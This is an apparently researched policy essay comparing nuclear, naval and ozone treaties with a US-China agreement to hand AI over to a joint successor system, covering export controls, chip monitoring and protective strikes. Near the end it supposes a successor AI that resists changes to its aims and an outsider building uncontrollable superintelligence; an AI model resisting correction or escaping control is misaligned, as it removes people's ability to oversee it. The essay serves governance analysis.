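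In START I, signed in 1991, the Soviet Union obtained a tighter ban on transfers. The two countries agreed not to give the strategic weapons covered by the treaty to third states. But the ban did not apply to existing "patterns of cooperation" between a party and a third state, which protected the sale of Trident to Britain without naming it. Gorbachev had tried to stop that sale in 1986 but accepted it in the treaty.

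Under the exception, the United States could keep supplying Britain but could not start selling Trident to other countries, such as West Germany or Japan. This benefited Moscow, because a known British programme of four submarines was a much smaller problem than an unlimited number of future customers.

### The techniques and their limits

By 1991 the two powers had tried five ways of dealing with weapons they did not control, often using several together. For the INF Treaty, for example, they left British and French forces unmentioned and also relied on a West German promise.

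| Technique | Example | Whom it bound | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | No limits on Britain, France or China in any of the five agreements | Nobody | Stop third-country forces from growing |
| Unilateral reservation | Semenov's statement on allied submarines, 1972 | Nobody, but it gave warning of a possible response | Make the other power accept the claim |
| Compensating margin | High SALT II ceilings; Soviet missiles kept in Asia until 1987 | Nobody | Survive deep cuts or a total ban |
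| Ban on transfers | ABM Treaty, Article IX; START I | The two powers | Prevent a third country from building its own weapons |
| Parallel promise | Kohl's declaration on the Pershing IA, 1987 | The third country | Work without that country's consent |

Only the last technique placed an obligation on a third country. It also produced the only third-country disarmament of the period, and the weapons involved needed American warheads to be used as nuclear weapons.

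### The arithmetic that made silence affordable

Moscow could accept these arrangements because the two main arsenals were far larger than the others. Estimates of the smaller stockpiles vary, but in 1975 Britain, France and China had perhaps 870 nuclear warheads between them. The United States had about 27,500 and the Soviet Union about 19,000, so the three countries' warheads equalled 1.9 percent of the superpowers' total. By 1985 the three had about 1,000, but the Soviet stockpile had doubled to roughly 39,000, while the American one had fallen to about 23,400. The three countries' share had therefore fallen to 1.6 percent, even though all of them had been modernising their forces.

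British and French forces mattered to Moscow to the extent that they added to the American arsenal. In 1985 the two countries had nearly 800 warheads, which increased the Western total by about 3 percent. Ignoring them completely would have caused a Soviet planner a smaller error than the usual uncertainty about how many American missiles would work.

The share was much larger in some categories that the treaties dealt with separately.

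| What is counted | Third countries | The two powers | Third-country share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warheads, 1975 | about 870 | about 46,500 | 1.9% |
| All warheads, 1985 | about 1,000 | about 62,400 | 1.6% |
| British and French missiles against the Vladivostok ceilings | 162 | 4,800 missile launchers and bombers | 3.4% |
| British and French submarine launchers against the SALT I ceilings | 144 | 1,660 | 8.7% |
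| British and French missiles against SS-20s in Europe, 1983 | 162 | 243 | 67% |

The last row leaves out the older Soviet missiles, and the United States had no comparable missiles in Europe until the end of that year. Even so, it helps explain why the dispute over compensation was so much fiercer in the INF talks than in SALT. British and French forces were negligible in the overall nuclear balance, but they were two-thirds the size of the Soviet force under negotiation. The superpowers could set them aside only because each had thousands of nuclear weapons of other types, and the Soviet Union could still target London and Paris with its own after scrapping every SS-20.

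British officials pointed out in 1980 that their arsenal looked modest beside the superpowers' but could still inflict enormous losses. Raising the Soviet ceiling by 162 missiles to compensate could have restored numerical equality, but it would not have protected Moscow, because the threat came from submarines that Soviet forces could not reliably find.

British, French and Chinese forces became harder to leave out whenever the superpowers discussed very low numbers. In July 1986 Reagan's aides drafted a letter to Gorbachev about eliminating ballistic missiles that raised the possibility of getting rid of British, French and Chinese ones too. They removed the passage after Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, objected. After Reykjavik, where Reagan proposed that the superpowers scrap all their ballistic missiles within ten years, Secretary of State George Shultz said publicly that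 the superpowers would not do so and "leave some other countries with them." Thatcher herself had acknowledged to *Time* magazine in 1983 that if the two powers ever made massive cuts, Britain's weapons might have to be counted.

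## When did leaving third countries out stop working, and does the lesson carry over to AI?

During the Cold War, the two superpowers could leave British, French and Chinese weapons out of their treaties, mainly because their own arsenals were so much larger. That became harder after 2000. The INF Treaty on medium-range missiles collapsed in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Both times, American officials complained about China, which had signed neither treaty.

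### The end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty's ban on medium-range ground-launched missiles applied only to the United States and the Soviet Union, whose obligations Russia took over. In February 2007 Vladimir Putin complained at the Munich Security Conference that North Korea, South Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and Israel all had such missiles while Russia was not allowed any. He left out China, which probably had the largest force. That October the United States and Russia jointly invited other countries to give up these missiles too, and none did. Washington and Moscow had already destroyed theirs, so they had none left to give up in exchange.

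Russia could have left the treaty on six months' notice. Instead, according to American officials, it began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in about 2008. US intelligence later said that Russia first flew the missile beyond 500 kilometres, the lower limit of the ban, from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia replied that the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres, and accused Washington of its own breach, saying that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles.

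The Obama administration complained publicly about a Russian missile in 2014. In December 2018 NATO concluded that Russia had fielded the missile in violation of the INF Treaty (Lunn and Williams 2019, *The Demise of the INF Treaty*). The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

China was not a party to the INF Treaty, yet President Trump named it alongside Russia when he announced the US withdrawal. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, had told the Senate in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's missile force would have breached the treaty if China had been a party. Lunn and Williams observed that China's freedom to build these missiles was a significant part of the American debate, which it had not been during the Cold War. The day after the treaty ended, the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted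 to put such missiles in Asia. The US Army first deployed them overseas in April 2024, to the Philippines.

Russia's cheating probably still mattered more than China's missiles. Washington had put up with those missiles for decades without leaving the treaty, and its European allies would hardly have backed withdrawal if Russia had been complying. But China's build-up gave the United States something to gain from the treaty's end, and so less reason to keep trying to rescue it. Gassert and colleagues give China more weight, suggesting that future historians may see the treaty's end as collateral damage from both powers' failure to contain Beijing.

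The two causes may be connected, since the first alleged tests came about a year after Putin's complaint. Russia may have cheated because it resented its neighbours' freedom to build such missiles, or it may have used that freedom as an excuse. Press reports in 2019 placed most of the 9M729 units west of the Urals, within reach of Europe rather than China, which favours the second explanation. Either way, a government that thinks a treaty is unfair may prefer to stay in and cheat rather than leave. In a staged handover, a party worried about outsiders could do the same by hiding some of its chips.

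### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 missiles, submarines and aircraft, according to DW. In 2013 President Obama proposed cutting that by up to a third. Russian officials were unenthusiastic, and Zubenko reports that they linked further cuts to the inclusion of other nuclear states, such as Britain and France. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits.

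The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits informally for another year. Trump called this a "good idea", but Washington never formally answered, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

The next day Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, explained the decision to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. In DiNanno (2026), *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, he calls a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate" and points out that New START covered no Chinese weapons. Secretary of State Marco Rubio made the same argument in an article, Rubio (2026), *RUBIO*. He wrote that China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600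 warheads and was on course to pass 1,000 by 2030.

DiNanno also argued that China had used American and Russian restraint as an opportunity to expand. The dates only weakly support this, since by Rubio's figures China still had a small arsenal ten years after the two countries signed New START. Larger American and Russian forces would also hardly have given Beijing a reason to build less.

China was not the only obstacle. DiNanno complained at length about Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not limit, and Trump had said in January that he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese. China's growing arsenal was a reason not to renew the old limits for long, but Washington could still have accepted Putin's one-year offer while it looked for a wider treaty.

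A wider treaty has been out of reach because each government wants it to cover other countries' weapons. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told DiNanno that China would not join negotiations at this stage and that the two largest powers had to cut first. Bluewin reports that Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, says China's arsenal is not comparable with those of Russia and the United States, but that Britain's and France's cannot be ignored. The French Foreign Ministry's *Expiry of the New START Treaty* (2026) supports arms control between the states with the largest arsenals, which leaves France out.

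Russia insists on counting British and French warheads but leaves out China's, even though China has more. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), an annual survey by a Swedish research institute, gives China about 620. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons* gives France about 290 and Britain about 225, or 515 together. Russia presumably counts the British and French warheads because those countries are its opponents, not because of the size of their forces.

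On 4 December the Russian senator Alexei Meshkov repeated that any new reductions must count the whole Western arsenal. Aleshin (2026), in *В Совете Федерации указали на рост ядерных арсеналов Франции и Британии*, quotes him as saying that British and French forces grew while Russia and the United States were cutting theirs. But Britain had about 490 warheads in 1980 and France about 500 in 1990, and both have since cut by roughly half. Meshkov may be right about the future, because in March President Macron ordered an increase in French warheads and stopped publishing the total, as Flatoff (2026) reports in *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*.

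Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump told Fox News that China had asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 weapons, more than half of its stockpile of about 3,700. He said "you only need about ten" but that deep cuts would be hard for him. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia cut first, which may be a small opening.

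The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said he saw no grounds to expect formal talks, either with Washington alone or among the three countries (Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026)). Russia had said in February that it would keep to the New START limits as long as the United States did. So both countries may stay within the limits for a while without a treaty, but nobody is inspecting their arsenals.

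### The same small force against smaller arsenals

British, French and Chinese nuclear weapons now matter more mainly because the American and Russian arsenals have shrunk. In 1985 the three countries had about 1,000 warheads, equal to 1.6 percent of the American and Soviet total. They now have about 1,135. SIPRI estimates that Russia and the United States hold 83 percent of the world's 9,745 usable warheads, or about 8,100, so the three countries' warheads now equal 14 percent of the two powers' total. If the three had added no warheads since 1985, the figure would still be more than 12 percent.

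In the table, British and French forces stay at today's 515 warheads, and only the limit on each of the two powers changes. The comparison is rough because treaties count deployed weapons by their own rules, and the 515 includes some undeployed ones.

| Limit for each power | British and French warheads compared with one power's limit | Western warheads for each Russian one |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (START I, 1991) | 9% | 1.1 |
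| 1,550 (New START) | 33% | 1.3 |
| About 1,030 (Obama's 2013 proposal) | 50% | 1.5 |
| 500 | 103% | 2.0 |
| 10 (Trump's remark) | more than 50 times as many | more than 50 |

Obama's proposal would therefore have hurt Russia more than the United States, although both would have cut equally. If each superpower had only ten warheads, Trump's figure, France would have 29 times as many as either.

A staged handover would eventually reduce the two national AI systems to zero. If the United States and China each start with 100 units of compute and an outsider has 20, then once both have converted 80 percent of their chips, each has 20 units left under its own command, the same as the outsider.

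But the converted chips would still be working. The joint successor would run on 200 units by then, ten times the outsider's compute, so the power would have moved to the successor. Its rules would determine whether it protected either country. If it could act against an outsider only when both governments agreed, either China or the United States could block a response to an outsider it liked. Neither country would have a national AI in reserve, whereas the superpowers kept thousands of other warheads after the INF Treaty.

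### An escalator clause at sea

Naval powers faced a similar problem in 1930 and wrote a remedy into their treaty. At the London Naval Conference, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy signed the treaty but did not accept the part containing those limits. Italy demanded a fleet equal to France's, and France refused because it had coasts on two seas and a large empire to defend. Britain did not want to cap its own fleet while France and Italy could build freely.

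The remedy was Article 21, the original escalator clause, which let a party exceed its limits if it thought that an outsider's new ships materially affected its security. The party had to tell the other two how much it would add, in which class of ship, and why, but it did not need their permission. They could then increase the same class in proportion.

Britain used the escalator clause in 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it should have scrapped, which put it 27 percent over its limit of 150,000 tons. Japan could then exceed its own limit of 105,500 tons by the same proportion, about 28,000 tons, although the ships that worried Britain were in Europe. Such a clause can therefore spread an arms race from one region to another.

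On balance, the clause probably made the treaty more stable. Britain might not have signed without it, and its only effect in more than six years was to keep some old destroyers in service. The treaty ended because Japan, one of the parties, had come to resent having a smaller allowance than the other two. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the older treaty limiting battleships, and it let the London limits lapse at the end of 1936.

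The successor treaty's escape clause worked as its drafters intended, but the limit came to restrain very little because the outsider was as strong as the parties. Britain, the United States and France agreed in 1936 to limit battleships to 35,000 tons, again with a right to go higher if an outsider did. Japan stayed out and would not say what it was building. In 1938 the three countries raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was building the *Yamato*, of more than 60,000 tons.

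In an AI handover, an escalator clause could let each country bring back part of its national system if an outsider advanced too far. Each would then have to keep a model and some unconverted chips in reserve, and could decide for itself when to use them. That would remove the main attraction of a handover, that neither side has anything to go back to. A clause that instead let the two powers enlarge their joint successor would be safer, but Washington and Beijing would have to agree on which outsiders were dangerous.

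### Why the test ban survived

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty held although two major powers refused to join. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than a hundred countries signed within months, but France and China did not. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, and the two countries carried out more than 60 atmospheric tests after the ban. No country left the treaty before France moved its tests underground in 1975 and China carried out its last atmospheric test in 1980.

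The main reason was that the superpowers kept improving their weapons. The treaty allowed underground tests, and they went on to hold well over a thousand. France and China were still developing weapons that the superpowers already had. China tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1967 and France in 1968, while the United States had done so in 1952.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty achieved most of its benefits without France and China. One of the main benefits was less radioactive fallout, and American and Soviet atmospheric tests had released about 400 megatons of explosive energy in total, while all the French and Chinese ones came to about 30. A party could also leave on three months' notice, and the United States kept itself ready to resume atmospheric testing.

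A handover would resemble the test ban only if the joint successor kept improving, as the superpowers' weapons did through underground testing. If it stopped improving, outsiders could catch up and pass it. A handover that left some developers out might not bring a proportional share of the benefit either. Fallout from thirty megatons of French and Chinese tests did not cancel the benefit of ending the superpowers' atmospheric tests, but a single outsider that built an uncontrollable superintelligence could cancel most of the benefit of a handover.

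### Where the comparison with AI fails

A country with a few hundred warheads can deter one with thousands. In 1985 China had about 240 and did not need to match the Soviet arsenal to be safe, and the superpowers did not need to react to every warhead China added. An AI programme may have no comparable level at which it is good enough. If AI systems increasingly do the research that improves them, a small lead could become a large one, and the country that fell behind might have no reliable way to deter the leader.

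An outsider could be a much more urgent problem in AI than China is in nuclear weapons, or a less urgent one, depending on how fast ideas spread after a halt. By Rubio's figures, China's stockpile roughly tripled between 2020 and 2026, which is growth of about 20 percent a year. At that rate, China would take about ten years to match today's American stockpile, which is six times as large. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, an AI outsider with a sixth of the leaders' compute could match their last model in less than two years. If algorithms improved by 12 percent a year, it would need about 16 years.

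Governments own nuclear warheads and have to keep them at physical sites. Researchers found China's new missile fields on commercial satellite photographs in 2021, while many of the silos were still under construction, so other countries had years to react. By contrast, an outsider could come close to the AI frontier in a day by stealing a copy of a leading model's weights, and nobody might notice until it used them. The number of chips it had would still limit how many copies it could run, so chips are the closest equivalent in AI to missiles that inspectors can count.

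An AI outsider allied to neither the United States nor China could be easier to deal with than Britain and France were, because it would worry both governments and they could act together. British and French weapons threatened only Moscow. But many of the countries most able to build advanced AI, such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, are American allies, and Russia is much closer to Beijing than to Washington. The two governments might repeat the argument that has blocked a successor to New START, with China demanding limits on American allies and the United States demanding limits on Russia.

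China and the United States would also still have nuclear weapons, unless they gave the joint successor control of those too. An outsider that overtook them in AI would have to consider those weapons before threatening either country. But nuclear weapons could not stop the outsider from taking over markets or stealing secrets. They would also protect the two powers only as long as the outsider's AI could not find their submarines or disable their command systems.

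## How could the two powers hold back outsiders or bring them in?

Washington and Beijing could not bind anyone else by signing a handover treaty. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out how treaties work, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state "without its consent", which must be given in writing. Rights are easier to grant because the convention presumes that a state accepts them unless it objects. The United States never ratified the convention but treats most of it as binding custom, and China joined in 1997.

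A United Nations Security Council resolution is the one quick legal way for the two powers to bind outsiders, because the Council can impose duties on every UN member. In 2004, for example, it ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of terrorists' hands. The United States and China have permanent seats, but so do Britain, France and Russia, which would probably be outsiders themselves and could each veto a resolution.

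Without such a resolution, the two powers would have to rely on pressure, rewards and force. The MIRI draft treaty of November 2025 is the most detailed plan for using them. It would halt superintelligence development and does not provide for a joint successor, but two powers could use most of the same tools during a handover. It would create an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, that governs by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body that tracks chips and runs inspections.

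Under the draft, members other than the United States and China must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop non-party states from developing superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), these members need not enforce the ban in those states themselves. The United States and China would probably do most of the enforcing.

### Denying chips

The central measure is an export ban, under which parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to non-party states. Parties would also need permission to sell those states ordinary processors made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, including the chips in phones and laptops. Either member of the Council could veto a sale, so Beijing could block chips for an American ally that stayed out, and Washington could do the same to a country friendly to China.

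A ban on new chips depends on production staying in a few countries that all cooperate. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, doubt that export controls work without much stricter policing. They point out that Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that at least eleven Chinese organisations had sought restricted chips through cloud services. They also cite estimates that the current chokepoints will last five to ten years. They disclose that an AI model largely wrote the section with these figures, so the estimate deserves some caution. If it is right, a handover meant to last for decades would last longer than its main means of control.

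The ban would also not affect chips that outsiders already had. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most the draft allows for a single training run. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 H100s would need less than three hours. MIRI expects the outsiders' stock to shrink as chips break down and become obsolete.

Whether an export ban would be enough to hold back outsiders depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose an outsider loses a quarter of its chips each year and cannot replace them. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the remaining chips can do 2.25 times as much useful training as the full stock did the year before. If algorithms improve by only 12 percent a year, the outsider's training capacity falls by about 16 percent a year. An export ban therefore needs to be combined with a restraint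 on research.

### Finding the chips that remain

Parties would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared and monitored sites. They would update their lists every 90 days, and each site might have to be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport so that inspectors could reach it. These rules would not apply to a non-party, although careful records inside the coalition would make it easier to notice chips leaking out.

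To monitor activity outside the coalition, the two powers would depend on satellites, spies and whistleblowers. The draft encourages but does not require other parties to help. The Council could call an inspection in a party's territory at 24 hours' notice, but could only ask a non-party for information. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding a site may become quite difficult below 100.

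Unmonitored countries would also make the two powers suspicious of each other. MIRI warns that a party could secretly move research to a non-party state. If a large data centre opened in an American ally that had refused to join, Chinese officials would have to work out whether it was really an American project. So even an outsider with no ambitions of its own could endanger a staged handover.

### Restricting help from people and companies

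The draft's do-not-assist rule is meant to stop expertise from leaving. Parties could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, or supply tools for it. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop its part of the work.

The rule is more practical than it sounds because few people can lead this research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model.

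The treaty would still not bind a French researcher working in Paris if France stayed out, and its ban on publishing might fail in American courts. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case once similar information had appeared elsewhere. The courts never settled whether the government could keep privately developed nuclear information secret, and they might be less willing to let it suppress a paper on training algorithms.

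### Rewards and trade penalties

Only countries that joined the agreement could own large numbers of AI chips, and MIRI also proposes giving them access to the coalition's computing clusters for useful applications, with technical help and lower costs for poorer countries. These benefits would attract a country only if it expected to gain more from supervised computing than from its own chips and the open-weight models it had already downloaded.

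An outside state would also have to trust the supplier. An American ally that lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 might ask for chips on its own soil, which the coalition would be more reluctant to provide.

A handover might make that request easier to grant. The two powers could supply chips that run only the joint successor. If the locks held, a country could use the chips at home but couldn't train a rival model on them. It would still depend on the two powers for repairs and replacements.

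MIRI suggests import bans, though the draft treaty does not include them. Members would refuse AI services from non-party states, partly to protect their own companies. Such a ban could hurt a company that wanted to sell a chatbot in America and China, but it would have little effect on a government building AI for its armed forces. Customs officers would also find it hard to tell whether a foreign company had used banned AI to design an ordinary product.

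### Force and the right to leave

If these measures failed, the draft would allow what it calls protective actions. Any party could act against a state or group, inside or outside the treaty, if it had credible evidence that the target was trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, parties would first try sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. They could then sabotage computers, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not annex territory or try to change the regime. Other parties would promise not to retaliate.

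A country could become a target without doing anything unusual by today's standards. The draft presumes that unauthorised AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, and its training limit is about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

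Scher and colleagues justify protective actions as self-defence, which the UN Charter permits "if an armed attack occurs". Governments disagree about how far this allows a state to strike first. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council condemned the raid unanimously, with American support. The Vienna Convention also voids any treaty obtained through an unlawful threat of force, so an outsider that joined to avoid air strikes could later reject the treaty as void.

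Force may also only delay a programme. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly made by the United States and Israel, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. They also cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, which suggest that Stuxnet had not ended the programme. Iraq began a larger effort in secret after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, and some historians think the bombing was the reason. A strike on a data centre in Russia, France, Britain or India would risk nuclear war, and their governments might not believe the threat.

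A party could leave the treaty on 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to send its large clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad to a place the Council approved, or permanently disable them. After leaving, it would still face protective actions if it tried to build superintelligence.

A country determined to race would have little reason to hand over its chips first, so the clause depends on the remaining parties being strong enough to enforce it. They might be strong enough against a small country, but not against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as kill switches that would let each power disable the other's clusters, or placing important data centres in third countries that could seize them if a party withdrew. The second option would give a few outsiders or small members real power over the United States and China.

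### A chip agreement without China

The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a narrower scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). His Secure Chips Agreement is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A new international agency would certify that a country regulated frontier AI properly, and participating states would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to certified countries. Certified countries could continue frontier training, which the MIRI draft would prohibit.

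The scheme would need few participants. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips have between one and three suppliers, while each of the sensitive goods covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The important companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips, so the controls would not affect most of the industry.

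Belfield expects that the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, which makes the scheme a poor basis for a bilateral handover. As the main outsider, China could in principle gain access to chips by accepting the safeguards, but it would be applying to an agency run by its rival. The MIRI draft avoids this by giving China a veto from the start.

Belfield also argues that countries could not defeat the controls by stockpiling, because chips go out of date so quickly that a company must keep buying new ones to stay at the frontier. This is true in a race, but if a handover froze the frontier, a stockpile of old chips might be enough to stay there.

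He acknowledges that a non-proliferation scheme rewards smuggling, research into cheaper training methods and the building of rival chip industries. He also expects resentment from large chip buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. There is already some evidence of this problem. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave about 18 close partners nearly free access to American chips and capped sales to most other countries. The Trump administration cancelled it that May, two days before companies had to comply, complaining that it demoted dozens of friendly countries to second-tier status.

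### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known case of two rivals drafting rules for everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the negotiations in Geneva and presented identical drafts in August 1967. Those drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and other countries without nuclear weapons wanted more in return for giving them up. The final text, which took effect in 1970, includes a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

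The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty now has 191 parties. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and today nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American security guarantees and private pressure also restrained allies such as West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. But it offered countries a respectable way to give up nuclear weapons programs. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined in 1991. France and China stayed out until 1992, more than two decades after the treaty took effect.

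India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it thought it unfair that some countries could have nuclear weapons and others could not. In 1974 it tested a device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Dodge and Hochberg cite Atoms for Peace, the American programme that spread such technology, to argue that sharing the benefits of a dangerous technology also spreads the means to misuse it. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out and built weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions have not made it disarm.

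India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to sell it civilian technology, one of the rewards meant for members. By then India was a large market and a useful partner for Washington. A similarly valuable country that refused to join an AI agreement might expect the same treatment eventually.

The nuclear powers have been slow to keep their promises under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, partly in return for a promise to conclude a complete test ban. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has never taken effect, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the nuclear powers has joined. Given this record, a government considering whether to give up its AI chips would have reason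 to ask for the promised benefits first.

Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but they think a similar record would not be good enough for superintelligence. Four countries outside the treaty have nuclear weapons and the world has survived, but Scher and colleagues think one outsider with a superintelligence could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

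### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 drew states in more successfully. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed it on the first day, and a country that stayed out might have hoped to keep making CFCs and sell them to the countries that had cut production.

Trade limits removed most of that advantage. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-parties, later stopped exporting CFCs to them, and then banned imports of their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each new member shrank the market open to non-parties. A non-party could avoid the limits by showing that it complied anyway, so members were penalising pollution rather than the refusal to sign. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992.

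The protocol also could not take effect until at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. That rule reassured early members that they would not be acting alone. The United States and China have about 82 percent of the world's AI chips, so they could meet a similar two-thirds threshold for compute by themselves. The number of states would be the harder condition to meet.

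Penalties did not persuade China and India, the largest developing countries, to join the Montreal Protocol. Both wanted money and technology, and in 1990 the members created a fund of $160 million for three years, which would rise to $240 million if both joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol, and the world has now phased out about 99 percent of the substances it controls.

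An AI agreement would have a harder task than the Montreal Protocol did. Chemical companies were already developing substitutes for CFCs, so countries could keep their refrigerators. A country that gave up independent AI would have a comparable substitute only if it could rely on the joint successor. Members of the protocol also decided in 1993 that it was impractical to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Goods designed with the help of a non-party's AI would pose the same problem.

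Atmospheric measurements can reveal violations of the ban on CFCs. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. In 2019 another team traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. No similar measurement could reveal a secret training run, although a large run would use a noticeable amount of electricity.

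MIRI doubts that non-proliferation is the best comparison. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) instead compares an AI agreement with a wartime alliance, such as the one between Britain and the Soviet Union against Hitler. On this view, states would join because they feared superintelligence more than they distrusted each other. That might explain why Washington and Beijing would sign, but governments that did not share the fear would need another reason to join. Wartime alliances also tend to end with the war, as MIRI recognises, whereas a joint successor could be permanent.

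### The objection from consent

Other states could reasonably object that two governments had chosen the aims of an AI that everyone would live under. Even countries that joined the MIRI draft treaty would have little control over it. The Executive Council could amend the treaty by consensus, without other members ratifying the change. Other parties could recommend amendments and, if invited, attend meetings. Any medium-sized training run in their territory would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector.

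A joint successor AI would matter more to outsiders than a treaty because its designers would have to choose its goals. The official goal of Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* is for everyone to flourish, but two governments and their AIs decide what flourishing means. Other states might have no way to opt out of an AI that resisted changes to its aims and ran most of the world's data centres, whereas they can leave a treaty, though with serious consequences.

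In 1973 a much weaker agreement between two rivals alarmed other governments. That June Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, in which they promised to consult each other urgently in a nuclear crisis. Brezhnev had wanted the two powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other, which would have undermined the American promise to defend Western Europe with them. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, spent about a year weakening the text, with secret help from the British diplomat Thomas Brimelow. The final version stated that it did not affect either power's obligations to its allies.

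Many NATO governments learned of the text only shortly before the signing. French officials worried about a "condominium", meaning joint rule by the two superpowers. Chinese leaders accused Washington and Moscow of trying to dominate the world together, and feared that the Soviet Union would feel freer to threaten China. France and China could not prevent the agreement, and both continued to build their own nuclear weapons.

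The events of that October partly justified the complaints. After Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, Kissinger and Brezhnev settled the terms of a ceasefire in Moscow, and the Security Council adopted them the next day. When the two powers quarrelled over enforcing the ceasefire, the United States put its forces on nuclear alert worldwide, including in Europe, without first consulting its allies. The French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, complained that the superpowers had treated Europe as a "non-person". The two powers had made decisions that endangered other countries without asking them, but they had not ruled jointly, since they came close to a confrontation.

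The 1973 agreement created no new institution and required nothing of other states. A joint successor would create an institution and impose requirements on other states, so the reaction would probably be much stronger. Britain had helped draft the 1973 text and complained far less in public than France did, which suggests that early consultation can matter as much as content.

### How the two powers might answer it

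A successful handover would remove at least some of the choices that countries now have about AI. Most countries already use models that American or Chinese developers designed, but they can usually change supplier, run an open-weight model or try to build their own. This weakens the reply that nobody outside a few companies has consented to AI as it is now.

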